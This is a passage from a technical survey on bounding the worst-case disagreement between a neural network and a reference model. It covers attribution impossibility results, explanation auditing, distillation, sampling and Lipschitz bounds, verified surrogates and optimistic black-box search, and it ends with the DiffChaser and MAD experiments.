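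With a single feature, the score is that gap. If the baseline is uniform on $[0,1]$, the SHAP score at $x = 0.2$ is −0.3 for $f_0$ and −0.3008 for $f$. The bump affects this score only by raising the average output of $f$ by 0.0008. SHAP also gives a list of numbers for one input rather than a function with a region where it applies, so it provides no $g$ to use in the triangle inequality.

A distilled global surrogate, which is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, does provide a $g$ for the whole input space. Distillation typically minimises the average error over a sample, so any guarantees it has apply to the distribution the sample came from.

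### What attributions leave undetermined

If two networks have the same attribution scores at every tested input, they may still work differently, even near those inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of attribution methods, it is unsafe to infer from matching scores that the networks work in the same way there.

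Their theorems cover attributions with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the gap between $f(x)$ and the average output over the baseline. Linearity, as they define it, means if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input to $x$.

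There are also two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the interval around $x$ where we want to know the model's behaviour, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that interval with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

Under these assumptions, every local behaviour is compatible with every score. For example, let $h(x)$ fall linearly from 0.4 at $x = 0$ to 0 at $x = 0.4$, and then rise linearly to 1.4 at $x = 1$. Like $f_0(x) = x$, $h$ outputs 0.2 at $x = 0.2$ and has an average of 0.5 over the interval. Both models therefore have a SHAP score of −0.3 at $x = 0.2$, but $f_0$ is rising there and $h$ is falling. The maximum deviation between them is 0.4. The steep rise on the right of $h$ gives it the required average, and we could choose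 other shapes there to get any other score.

Suppose someone uses the score to test whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues measure such a test by its probability of being right when the output rises and its probability of being right when it falls, each for the model on which the test does worst. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

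This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce models like $h$, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. On 20 test examples per network, they checked if attributions could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because those networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

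*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) disputes that complexity is what makes attributions fail. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups of features can succeed there. Group scores therefore offer a way to describe a model, but they don't supply an error bound over a certification set.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to other kinds of explanation. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what we know about it and its output at $x$. An explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that match it makes the set less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity (roughly, how well functions in the set can fit random noise). By this definition, gradients are uninformative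 if we know only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree.

The running example makes the result for gradients plausible. At $x = 0.2$, $f$ and $f_0$ have the same output and slope, and neither restricts what happens at 0.7. (The example has kinks, but rounding them off would change nothing important.) Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative if the model's gradients and curvature are small, counterfactual explanations (nearby inputs that would change the decision) if the model has a limited Lipschitz constant, and SHAP if the decision tree is shallow. Much the same properties make the maximum deviation easier to bound directly, so explanations become informative about the rest of the input space in the cases where we need them least.

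### Checking local explanations from the outside

An explanation may also come from someone with an interest in the result, such as a lender explaining its own decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many decisions an outsider would need to see to check such explanations.

Here, a local explanation of a classifier $f$ at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ meant to imitate $f$ in that region. Its local loss is the share of the data in $R_x$ on which $g_x$ and $f$ give different labels. An auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate how often the local loss exceeds a chosen threshold.

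The number of decisions an audit requires depends on the locality of the explanations, which is the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. Suppose each region contains one applicant in a million. After a thousand decisions, most regions contain only the applicant they were built around, so the auditor has no other decision to check the explanation against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required number grows almost in inverse proportion to the locality, even if every explanation is as simple as "everyone in this box gets the same answer". They also give an auditing procedure for which the number of decisions needed grows at about the same rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

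In high dimensions the regions may have to be tiny. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with one label on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If we explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear classifier on a ball around it, either the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which is less than one part in a billion for $d = 20$.

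These results assume an auditor who can't choose the inputs or look inside the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that an auditor with more access might avoid the problem. Someone comparing two networks of their own has that access and can sample as many points as they like inside each region.

But even with full access, small regions are a problem for bounding the maximum deviation, because local surrogates can yield a bound only if their regions together cover the certification set. In the spheres example, covering the outer sphere with sufficiently accurate explanations of this kind takes at least $3^{d-2}$ balls, or about 387 million in 20 dimensions. "Sufficiently accurate" still allows errors on up to a sixth of the data in each ball, so even a successful audit would establish something much weaker than uniform fidelity.

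### When distillation is exact

Distillation theory leaves more room for optimism, because it lets the method use everything about the network, including its weights. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines the task by analogy with the standard theory of learning from examples. The input is a known model $f$ and a sample from an unknown distribution. The output is a simpler model $g$, which must with high probability have a small error

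$$\mathrm{error}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g(x) \ne f(x)].$$

This again measures how often the surrogate is wrong under one distribution. One of the main theorems shows that if models from one class can be distilled into another to any desired accuracy, about $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ samples suffice for an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, regardless of how large the two classes are. The computation may still be infeasible, and the number of samples grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

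Under strong assumptions, though, distillation can be exact. Suppose a network with $d$ binary inputs computes a function that depends on only $k$ of them. A known algorithm can find those $k$ inputs and the function's complete output table by querying the network, with any desired success probability below 1. For five relevant inputs among 1,000, this takes a few hundred queries, ignoring constant factors. The resulting table matches the network on all $2^{1000}$ inputs, so the middle term of the triangle inequality is zero.

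Boix-Adserà's own algorithm extracts decision trees. It assumes that the network computes a small tree, and that each partial path through the tree ("income is high and debt is low", say) corresponds to a weighted sum of the activations of the network's units. The algorithm looks for conditions that such sums can represent and builds the tree from them. With queries alone this problem is NP-hard, so access to the network's internals matters. In experiments, the algorithm recovered trees from deep networks trained to learn a decision tree.

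Here a small enough average error implies no error at all. If two trees of depth $r$ disagree on one input, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. When inputs are binary, those two leaves together fix at most $2r$ bits, so the trees disagree on at least 1 in $2^{2r}$ of all possible inputs. For depth 3, that is 1 in 64. So if the network itself computes a tree of depth 3, any tree of that depth that disagrees with it on fewer than 1 in 64 of all possible inputs agrees with it everywhere.

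The weak point is the assumption about the network. If the network computes a depth-3 tree except on one strange input, the algorithm will very likely return the tree and miss the exception. We compute a maximum deviation to find such exceptions, so we can't assume there are none. Boix-Adserà also states that many trained networks compute functions that no small tree can express.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when small decision trees can approximate a yes-or-no classifier. They find that if there is any non-trivial guarantee on how complex the approximating trees need to be, then trees of some constant depth suffice for every distribution and every level of accuracy. For any finite list of inputs, we can then give each input equal weight and require an error smaller than one input's share. The resulting tree matches the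 classifier on the entire list, and its depth doesn't depend on the list's length. So average fidelity under every possible distribution is nearly as strong as uniform fidelity, and much stronger than average fidelity under only the distribution that produced the test data.

### Percentiles and random samples

Wei and colleagues suggested fitting the surrogate by quantile regression as a practical compromise. Ordinary regression estimates the average output, whereas quantile regression penalises underestimates and overestimates unequally, so that a chosen share of the outputs, say 99%, falls at or below the fitted function. Wei and colleagues left open whether this could give even an approximate guarantee for the middle term.

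The running example suggests that it can't do so without further assumptions. The bump occupies 0.2% of the interval, so the 99th percentile of the error of $g(x) = x$ is zero, and quantile regression for that percentile gives the same line again. The 99.9th percentile of the error is 0.4. Higher percentiles would approach 0.8, but we could never know that we had reached the largest error, since there might be another, narrower bump.

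Conformal prediction has the same limitation, although its guarantee is rigorous. One measures the surrogate's errors on a separate calibration sample and reports the 90th percentile, for example, as a margin. The surrogate's error on a new input from the same distribution will then fall within the margin with about 90% probability. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends such margins for surrogate models because approximation theorems for neural networks don't guarantee accuracy on unseen data. For $g(x) = x$, a 99% conformal margin would almost certainly be zero, and this would be correct because the surrogate is exact on 99.8% of new inputs.

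We can also sample inputs and look for errors above some threshold. If $p$ is the probability of such an error, $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. After 1,000 draws without such an error, we can say with 95% confidence that errors above the threshold affect at most 0.3% of inputs, but we don't learn how large those errors can be. In the running example, the true share is at most 0.2%, and that would still hold if the bump were 800 high instead of 0.8.

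Dhurandhar and Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later used sampling to certify explanations. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) takes a local explanation and looks for the largest cube around the input in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. The algorithm queries the model inside a cube, then tries a smaller cube if it finds a violation and a larger one if it doesn't. This addresses the right quantity, which is the worst fidelity in a region rather than the average.

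However, with a finite number of queries the certificate is only probabilistic. For $Q$ uniformly random queries, the probability of getting within a chosen margin of the worst fidelity is at least

$$1 - e^{-QF},$$

where $F$ is the share of the region in which the fidelity is within that margin of the worst. Suppose we test $g(x) = x$ on the whole interval with 1,000 queries and want to come within 0.1 of the true maximum error. Only 0.025% of the interval has an error above 0.7, so the probability of success is about 22%. In practice, we wouldn't know this, because $F$ depends on the very spike we are looking for and has to be estimated. Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer strategies that concentrate queries around the least faithful points found so far, which helps if the fidelity gets worse gradually on the way to its minimum.

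### Adding a limit on the rate of change

To turn a sample or an average into a uniform bound, we need to rule out narrow spikes. As before, a Lipschitz constant does this. If the surrogate's error is at most $e$ at the tested inputs, and no input in $C$ is farther than $r$ from one of them, the error everywhere in $C$ is at most

$$e + (L_f + L_g)\,r.$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g$. With the easily computed upper bound of 3,201 for $L_f$, and $L_g = 1$ for $g(x) = x$, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires about 16,000 evenly spaced test points. That is easy to do with one input, but ten inputs with the same constants would require about $10^{42}$ points.

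*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) derives uniform error bounds for neural surrogates from the same quantities: sample coverage, training error and smoothness constants. It explicitly presents the bounds as analytical tools, not verifiable certificates, because nobody has checked that the trained networks satisfy the assumptions.

A Lipschitz constant can convert the mean error into a bound on the maximum. If the error reaches $v$ at some point and can't change faster than $L$, it must stay above zero for some distance around that point, which raises the mean. When $C$ is the interval $[0,1]$, the mean absolute error $A$ is at least $v^2/(2L)$, provided $v$ is no larger than $L$. So the maximum error is at most $\sqrt{2LA}$. With $L = 800$ and $A = 0.0008$, this bound is 1.13, not far above the true maximum of 0.8.

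With more inputs, a spike can contain a large error and hardly affect the mean. On a cube with ten inputs, with distance measured by the largest change in any one input, the same reasoning with the same $L$ and $A$ gives a bound of about 283. Average fidelity therefore helps bound the worst case when a model has very few inputs and a known limit on its slope, but for most networks it is almost no help. The mean must also be the true mean over the whole certification set, because a sample that misses the spike would give a mean of zero.

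### Verifying the surrogate

The remaining option is to fit a surrogate $g$ by any convenient method and then prove its fidelity with a verifier. If $g$ is a decision tree, a verifier for single networks is enough, because $g$ has a constant output in each leaf.

1. For each leaf of $g$, compute a certified upper and lower bound on $f$ over the leaf's box.
2. Find the larger of the two distances between these bounds and the leaf's output.
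3. The largest such distance over all leaves is a certified bound on $\max D(f, g)$.

Once we have the bounds on $f$, we can reduce the certified error by moving each leaf's output to the midpoint between them. This may make the surrogate less accurate on average, as with the line $x + 0.4$.

But if we can do this for one comparison, we usually don't need the surrogate. If $f_0$ is a tree, we can run the verifier on its leaves, which bounds the deviation from $f_0$ without adding a surrogate's error. If $f_0$ is a network, we can give the verifier the joined network, although this is a harder problem.

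A certified surrogate is worth having when it will serve many comparisons. Suppose a company has ten networks for the same task and wants a bound for every pair. Without surrogates, it must solve 45 problems, each involving two networks. With surrogates, it needs ten certifications, and can then compare all 45 pairs of trees with little computation and add the two certified errors to each result. Likewise, once a network has a certified surrogate, bounding its disagreement with each additional interpretable reference takes little computation. The certificate also remains valid on any subset of the original certification set.

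The surrogate must be small enough to handle and accurate enough to be useful, which is a serious restriction for trees. To approximate a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 to within 1/16, a tree needs eight leaves. To approximate the average of ten such inputs to within 1/16 with boxes of equal size, it needs $8^{10}$ leaves, or about a billion. An additive model can represent that average exactly. So it makes sense to choose a type of surrogate that suits the network, and for images and text, Wei and colleagues suggest neural additive models, whose feature curves are small networks. Certification then requires a verifier that can handle $f$, which limits how large $f$ can be.

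### Where someone has proved fidelity

The gap that Wei and colleagues described in 2022 is still open for neural networks in general and has narrowed only in special cases, such as networks that meet Boix-Adserà's assumptions. For tree ensembles, a method for building exact surrogates already existed. The survey by Vidal and Ferry distinguishes surrogates with high empirical fidelity from faithful ones, which must equal the original model at every input. It describes a 2020 algorithm for "born-again trees", which converts an ensemble into the smallest single decision tree that computes the same function. With that tree as the surrogate, the middle term is zero. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and the algorithm does so by working through the regions into which the ensemble divides the input space.

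This would fit with another suggestion by Wei and colleagues, that a random forest or boosted ensemble might replicate a neural network closely enough on tabular data. The ensemble could then be converted into a single tree or searched directly with the clique method. Every step after the ensemble would come with a proof, but the step from the network to the ensemble would still rely on fidelity measured on average.

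Some neural surrogates in physics do have certified errors. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) studies networks that replace a numerical solver for partial differential equations. One takes the ratio of two electrical conductivities and predicts the resulting fields, which can be used to calculate an impedance. The paper computes certified intervals for the true impedance and compares them with 90% conformal intervals. It also finds that the impedance calculated from the predicted fields is more accurate than the network's direct prediction.

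A simulation has an advantage here over a credit model or an image classifier because its correct answer must satisfy a known equation. Each certified interval applies to the output for a single input, so bounding the middle term would require a limit on the width of these intervals over the entire certification set.

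## Searching for the largest deviation with black-box optimisation

When a network is too large to verify and has no certified surrogate, one can still search for inputs on which it disagrees with the reference. A black-box search only needs to run both models on inputs of its choice and compare the outputs, so it works for any architecture and size. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the deviation at $x$. The search queries an input, uses the deviation there to choose the next one, and finally returns the input $x_q$ with the largest deviation among its $q$ queries. Its simple regret is the amount by which it falls short of the true maximum:

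$$r_q = \max_{x \in C} \Delta(x) - \Delta(x_q).$$

The returned input is a witness, so the search gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation. To get an upper bound we would also have to know the regret, and we can't work that out from the queries alone. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove that no algorithm escapes this. For any number of queries, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant on which the algorithm almost certainly misses the maximum by as much as we like. An upper bound therefore requires a known limit on how fast $\Delta$ can change, such as a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. (Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general.)

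### Random draws and grids

In the running example, 1,000 random draws miss the bump with a probability of about 0.135. Random search does much worse when the networks have more inputs. With five inputs, a bump 0.002 wide along each axis fills $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$ of the unit cube, so a billion random draws would hit it with a probability of about 0.00003.

A fine enough grid can't miss the bump. Suppose we know that $\Delta$ has Lipschitz constant 800 and want its maximum to within 0.01. Every input must then lie within 0.0000125 of a grid point, which takes 40,000 points. With two inputs and the same constant, it takes 1.6 billion points if we measure distance by the larger change in either input. The algorithms below aim to use fewer queries by concentrating them where the deviation could still be large.

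### Optimistic tree search

Munos analyses Deterministic Optimistic Optimization (DOO) in *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness*. When $\Delta$ has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, DOO works as follows.

1. Treat the whole certification set as one cell and query its centre.
2. Give each cell an optimistic value, which is the deviation at its centre plus $L$ times the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the cell. The deviation can't exceed this value anywhere in the cell.
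3. Split the cell with the highest optimistic value and query the centres of the new cells.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the centre with the largest deviation.

At any time, the highest optimistic value among the unsplit cells is an upper bound on the maximum deviation.

In the running example, with $L = 800$ and cells split in half, DOO at first splits cells almost evenly across the interval, much like a grid, because almost all the deviations it measures are zero. After 1,023 queries, it has divided the interval into 512 cells, and its best witness has a deviation of 0.64. The cells with a zero at the centre now have an optimistic value of 0.78, which is below the true maximum, so DOO never splits them again. Another 14 queries around the bump raise the largest measured deviation to 0.798 and lower the upper bound to 0.802. DOO has then found the maximum to within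 0.01 with 1,037 queries instead of 40,000.

We can trust the upper bound only if the constant $L$ is large enough. If we wrongly assume $L = 100$, then after 257 queries the best witness is 0.175 and the supposed upper bound is 0.39, less than half the true maximum. We could not detect the error from the queries, because the steepest slope between any two queried points is about 90, below the assumed 100. Overestimating $L$ is safer but requires more queries. With $L = 3{,}202$, which is the product bound for $f$ plus 1 for $f_0$, DOO would need about four times as many.

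If we don't know a smoothness constant, we can use Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization (SOO), also from Munos. SOO sweeps repeatedly through the cells from the largest size to the smallest. At each size, it finds the cell with the largest measured deviation and splits it only if that deviation is at least as large as those of all the cells already split in that sweep. One sweep can therefore split both a large cell with a mediocre centre and a small cell with a better one, which is like trying many smoothness constants at once. Munos proves that SOO converges almost as fast as DOO with the best choice of smoothness. But SOO doesn't compute optimistic values, so it gives no upper bound.

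Hierarchical Optimistic Optimization (HOO) is the version for noisy measurements. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, developed it for problems such as pricing a product when demand is uncertain. HOO starts from the whole set and repeatedly moves to the half with the higher optimistic value until it reaches a cell it has not yet visited, where it queries a point. For a cell at depth $h$ with $T$ measurements so far, it computes

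$$U = \text{average measurement} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{T}} + \nu_1 \rho^h,$$

where $n$ is the total number of queries. The square root allows for noise and the last term for variation within the cell. The cell's optimistic value is then the smaller of $U$ and the higher of its two halves' values. The user has to supply $\nu_1$ and $\rho$, which encode the smoothness of the function. According to *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026), a later variant called HCT also assumes that the smoothness is known.

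### LIPO, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search

LIPO, the algorithm that Malherbe and Vayatis introduced, uses a Lipschitz constant without building a tree. It draws a random candidate $x$ and computes the largest deviation that $x$ could have given the earlier queries $X_1, \dots, X_t$:

$$\min_{i} \big(\Delta(X_i) + L\,\lVert x - X_i \rVert\big).$$

If this is lower than the best deviation so far, LIPO discards the candidate without running the networks. Otherwise it queries it.

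In the running example, the best deviation is zero until a query hits the bump. Every candidate passes LIPO's test until then, so LIPO is the same as random sampling and has the same 0.135 probability of missing the bump in 1,000 queries. Once LIPO has found a deviation of 0.4, it can discard every candidate within 0.0005 of a point where the deviation was zero.

Malherbe and Vayatis prove that LIPO is never worse than random sampling, and that its regret shrinks exponentially if the function has a single peak and falls off at least linearly around it. In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ queries and $d$ inputs, and *LIPO+* (2024) gives a matching guarantee for LIPO. At that rate, halving the regret with ten inputs takes 1,024 times as many queries. The functions behind this worst case are almost constant apart from a spike, and $\Delta$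 has this shape when two networks agree almost everywhere but differ grossly on a few inputs. Malherbe and Vayatis consider such functions of little practical interest, which may be true when tuning an industrial process but not when searching for rare disagreements. They also present an adaptive version, AdaLIPO, that estimates the Lipschitz constant during the search, but its estimate can be too low for the same reason that 100 looked plausible above.

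Wei and colleagues mention Bayesian optimisation as the other standard approach. It fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the deviations measured so far. The model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every other input, and the algorithm next queries an input where a high value seems likely or the uncertainty is large. It updates the model after each query, and this extra computation makes sense when queries are slow or expensive. But the model contains a length scale, the distance over which it treats deviations as similar, and this plays much the same role as a Lipschitz constant. With a length scale of 0.1 and fifty evenly spaced zeros in the running example, the model would predict zero deviation everywhere, with almost no uncertainty.

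Evolutionary search makes no explicit assumption about smoothness. It starts with a population of inputs, scores each one by its deviation, builds new inputs by combining and randomly changing the best ones, and repeats. This also works for discrete inputs such as prompts. To compare two language models, one could mutate a prompt by replacing a token, and score it by the total variation between the models' next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, which is too many to test exhaustively. Replacing a single word can also reverse a prompt's meaning, so a distance that makes the deviation smooth is hard to define. Evolutionary search can be used without such a distance, but it gives no useful bound on its regret.

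### Near-optimality dimension and regret rates

How fast a tree search converges depends on how much of the certification set has a deviation close to the maximum. Let $C_\varepsilon$ be the set of inputs whose deviation is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and let $N(C_{c\varepsilon}, \varepsilon)$ be the largest number of separate balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that fit into $C_{c\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$. The near-optimality dimension is

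$$v = \max\left(0,\ \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln N(C_{c\varepsilon}, \varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The number of balls then grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-v}$, so when $v$ is small, the search has few regions to choose between. With $d$ inputs and ordinary distance, $v$ is $0$ for a pointed peak that falls off linearly, $d/2$ for a rounded peak that falls off quadratically, and $d$ if the deviation is the same everywhere.

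Wei and colleagues used results about HOO to compare searches on different kinds of models. They call a function Lipschitz of order $\beta$ if it changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs raised to the power $\beta$, so $\beta = 1$ is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. They assume that an interpretable model consists of a small number of pieces that we can easily find, and that it is Lipschitz within each piece but may jump between pieces, as a decision tree does.

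If both models are interpretable, overlapping their pieces gives $\pi$ regions, at most the product of the two numbers of pieces. Within each region, the difference between the models is Lipschitz as well. The search divides its queries equally among the regions, and its regret is at most the largest regret in any of them. The bounds after $q$ queries are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

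| Models compared | Bound on simple regret |
|---|---|
| Two black boxes | $(\ln q / q)^{1/(v+2)}$ |
| Two interpretable models | $(\pi / q)^{\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ |
| One of each | Same as two black boxes |

An interpretable reference doesn't improve the bound when the other model is a black box, because the difference can be as rough as the black box. Wei and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions would help in that case.

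For 10,000 queries and a near-optimality dimension of 10, the expression for two black boxes is about 0.56. For two interpretable models with 16 regions, two inputs and order 1, it is 0.2. These numbers don't bound the regret, because they leave out constants that could be large. In the theorem by Bubeck and colleagues, the constant depends on the function we are searching, so we usually can't calculate it beforehand.

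### Is an interpretable pair easier to search?

The 0.56 and 0.2 also come from pairs that differ in both the kind of model and the dimension. If the black-box difference has two inputs and is Lipschitz of order 1, its near-optimality dimension is at most 2. The expression for two black boxes then falls to 0.17, slightly below the 0.2 for interpretable models. If both pairs have ten inputs, the value is 0.58 for the interpretable pair and 0.56 for the black boxes. Dividing the set into 16 regions makes the bound worse, because each region gets only a sixteenth of the queries. The benefit in the argument by Wei and colleagues comes from assuming that black boxes are much rougher, with $v$ far above $d/\beta$.

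ReLU networks aren't rough in that sense, because they are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces. They are therefore Lipschitz of order 1, and the near-optimality dimension of their difference is at most $d$. A large Lipschitz constant can still make them hard to search, and it is one of the constants that the rates omit. The running example has a pointed peak, so its near-optimality dimension is zero, the best possible. Munos proves that DOO's regret shrinks exponentially in this case, but the speed depends on a constant that is at least about 500 here, because 500 bumps of width 0.002 would fit side by side in the interval. The bound on the regret therefore halves only about once every 500 splits.

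The rates are also pessimistic for ordinary networks because HOO allows for noise, whereas a trained network normally gives the same output each time for the same input. DOO's rate for noise-free measurements is $q^{-1/v}$. With this rate, the figure for the black boxes at 10,000 queries falls from 0.56 to 0.40. By the same reasoning, the figure for the 16 regions falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

The assumption about interpretable models is reasonable for the trees, rule lists and linear models that motivated it, but exact methods make a search unnecessary for those models. The regret bound is more relevant to models with a few known regions and complicated behaviour inside them. It also covers networks designed to have a limited Lipschitz constant, which count as having a single region, so the bound depends on smoothness and known boundaries rather than on interpretability as such.

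The argument also depends on the deviation measure. It works for the plain difference between the outputs, and multiplying that difference by a positive constant changes only the Lipschitz constant. Wei and colleagues say that for polynomial or exponential measures the bound reverts to the black-box bound. This seems too cautious when the outputs are bounded, as probabilities are, because the square of a bounded Lipschitz function is also Lipschitz.

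### The cost of certifying a maximum

Finding the maximum can take far fewer queries than proving that it is the maximum. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study algorithms that must return their best input and a guaranteed upper bound on its regret. They mention nuclear engineering, where safety authorities may want a guarantee about the worst value a simulation can produce.

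Their simplest example is a constant function. Any single query finds its maximum, but certifying the maximum to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ queries, because a bump could be hiding in any gap. For other functions, the number of queries needed is nearly proportional to

$$\int_C \frac{dx}{(\Delta^* - \Delta(x) + \varepsilon)^d},$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the maximum. Inputs with a deviation far below the maximum add little to this integral, since a few queries can rule out large areas around them.

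For two identical networks with one input, the integral is 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, compared with about 1.24 for the running example. So if all we know about each pair is the constant 800, a pair that agrees perfectly is roughly 80 times harder to certify than a pair with a deviation of 0.8. The more faithfully a compressed network copies the original, the more queries it takes to certify. Proving that the deviation of two identical networks stays below 0.5 would take 800 queries with one input and $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ with five. Differential verification can use the weights, so it gets a bound of zero for identical networks almost immediately.

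Bachoc and colleagues prove that a certified version of DOO achieves this rate, and that no certified algorithm can do much better when the known constant is somewhat larger than the true one. Their lower bound also suggests that no certified algorithm can adapt to unknown smoothness the way SOO does. Piyavskii–Shubert, an older method, needs a similar number of queries but far more computation to choose each one.

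### What gradients add

With access to the weights, we can compute the gradient of the deviation, which gives the direction of steepest increase over all input coordinates. This takes only a few times as long as running the networks, whereas estimating the gradient from outputs would take at least 784 extra queries for a digit image with 784 pixels. The usual search starts at many different inputs, takes a series of steps along the gradient from each, and moves the input back into the certification set whenever a step leaves it.

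A gradient helps only where the difference between the two networks varies. In the running example, both networks have a slope of 1 on 99.8% of the interval, so the gradient of their difference is zero and a search that starts there doesn't move. A search that starts inside the bump climbs to the top. A thousand random starts therefore have the same probability of missing the bump as a thousand random queries, 0.135.

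Gradients can also fail to lead to a large deviation, even from a nearby input. Researchers who study adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies) call this gradient masking. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists several causes, including layers without a usable derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding to fewer bits, and training that makes gradients numerically vanish. Quantised networks have a similar problem, because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

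Until recently, the main way to detect gradient masking was to design a stronger attack and see whether it succeeded. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes this as often non-obvious and time-consuming, treats masking as a matter of degree, and looks for ways to measure it without a custom attack. When comparing two networks, it is sensible to use the scores before the softmax, which don't saturate, and to run at least one search that uses no gradients. If that search finds a larger deviation than the gradient-based searches, the gradients were probably misleading.

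### Searches on real networks

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary search to find images that a network and its compressed version label differently. It starts from an image that both networks label correctly and creates a population of 1,000 slightly noisy copies. In each generation, it selects images whose two highest class scores are nearly equal, because two similar networks are most likely to disagree close to a boundary between classes. It then exchanges pixels between the selected images and changes some pixels at random, keeping every image within a fixed distance of the original. The search stops when the networks choose different labels.

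The tests used two small digit-recognition networks, LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, and ResNet-20, which classifies small colour photographs. Xie and colleagues truncated 1%, 50% or 100% of each network's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They gave each tool 100 starting images and 120 seconds per image. DeepXplore, one of the two rival tools, follows gradients, and TensorFuzz tries to push a network into states that it hasn't been in before. The table shows the percentage of starting images from which each tool found a disagreement:

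| Network | Weights truncated | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| LeNet-1 | 50% | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95 | 6 | 0 |
| LeNet-5 | 50% | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet-20 | 50% | 100 | 7 | 35 |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100 | 21 | 40 |

The gradient-based tool did badly even though it had access to the weights. A likely reason is that the difference between a network and its 16-bit copy is mostly rounding error, which has no useful gradient. DiffChaser avoids this problem because it doesn't use the difference to guide its search. It needs only one network's scores and the other's label.

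Xie and colleagues also converted the networks for phones with TensorFlow Lite and CoreML. Even without quantisation, DiffChaser found disagreements for 4 to 18% of the starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85 to 100% with CoreML. They suggest that implementation issues or platform differences, such as floating-point precision, may be responsible.

These results show that it is easy to find label disagreements that an ordinary test set would miss. They give little information about the maximum deviation, because DiffChaser searches for near-ties, where the two networks' scores may barely differ. To find large deviations, the search would have to maximise the deviation itself instead of closeness to a tie, and continue after the first disagreement. This would require scores from both networks, and might not work as well on pairs that differ only by rounding.

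Two other methods look for inputs that separate the models more clearly. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) creates images that two models assign to different classes, then shows the images to people. Creating the images doesn't require correct labels. Since people's answers can't agree with both models, they count as evidence against at least one. The paper also explains that attacking a single network is a poor substitute, because an adversarial example for one model may fool the other in the same way, and the deviation between them can then be small. A search for the largest deviation should therefore use both models' outputs from the start.

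*I Am Going MAD* (2020) describes a maximum discrepancy competition, which compares ImageNet classifiers on images selected because the classifiers disagree about them. The competition revealed differences that were not apparent from the classifiers' accuracies, which are often very close. According to the paper, the method can only rank models relative to each other, and the selected images may be less meaningful if the models aren't reasonably good. Every witness is a realistic input because the images are existing photographs, and running the whole collection through both networks gives the exact maximum disagreement over that collection.

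### Extreme-value estimates

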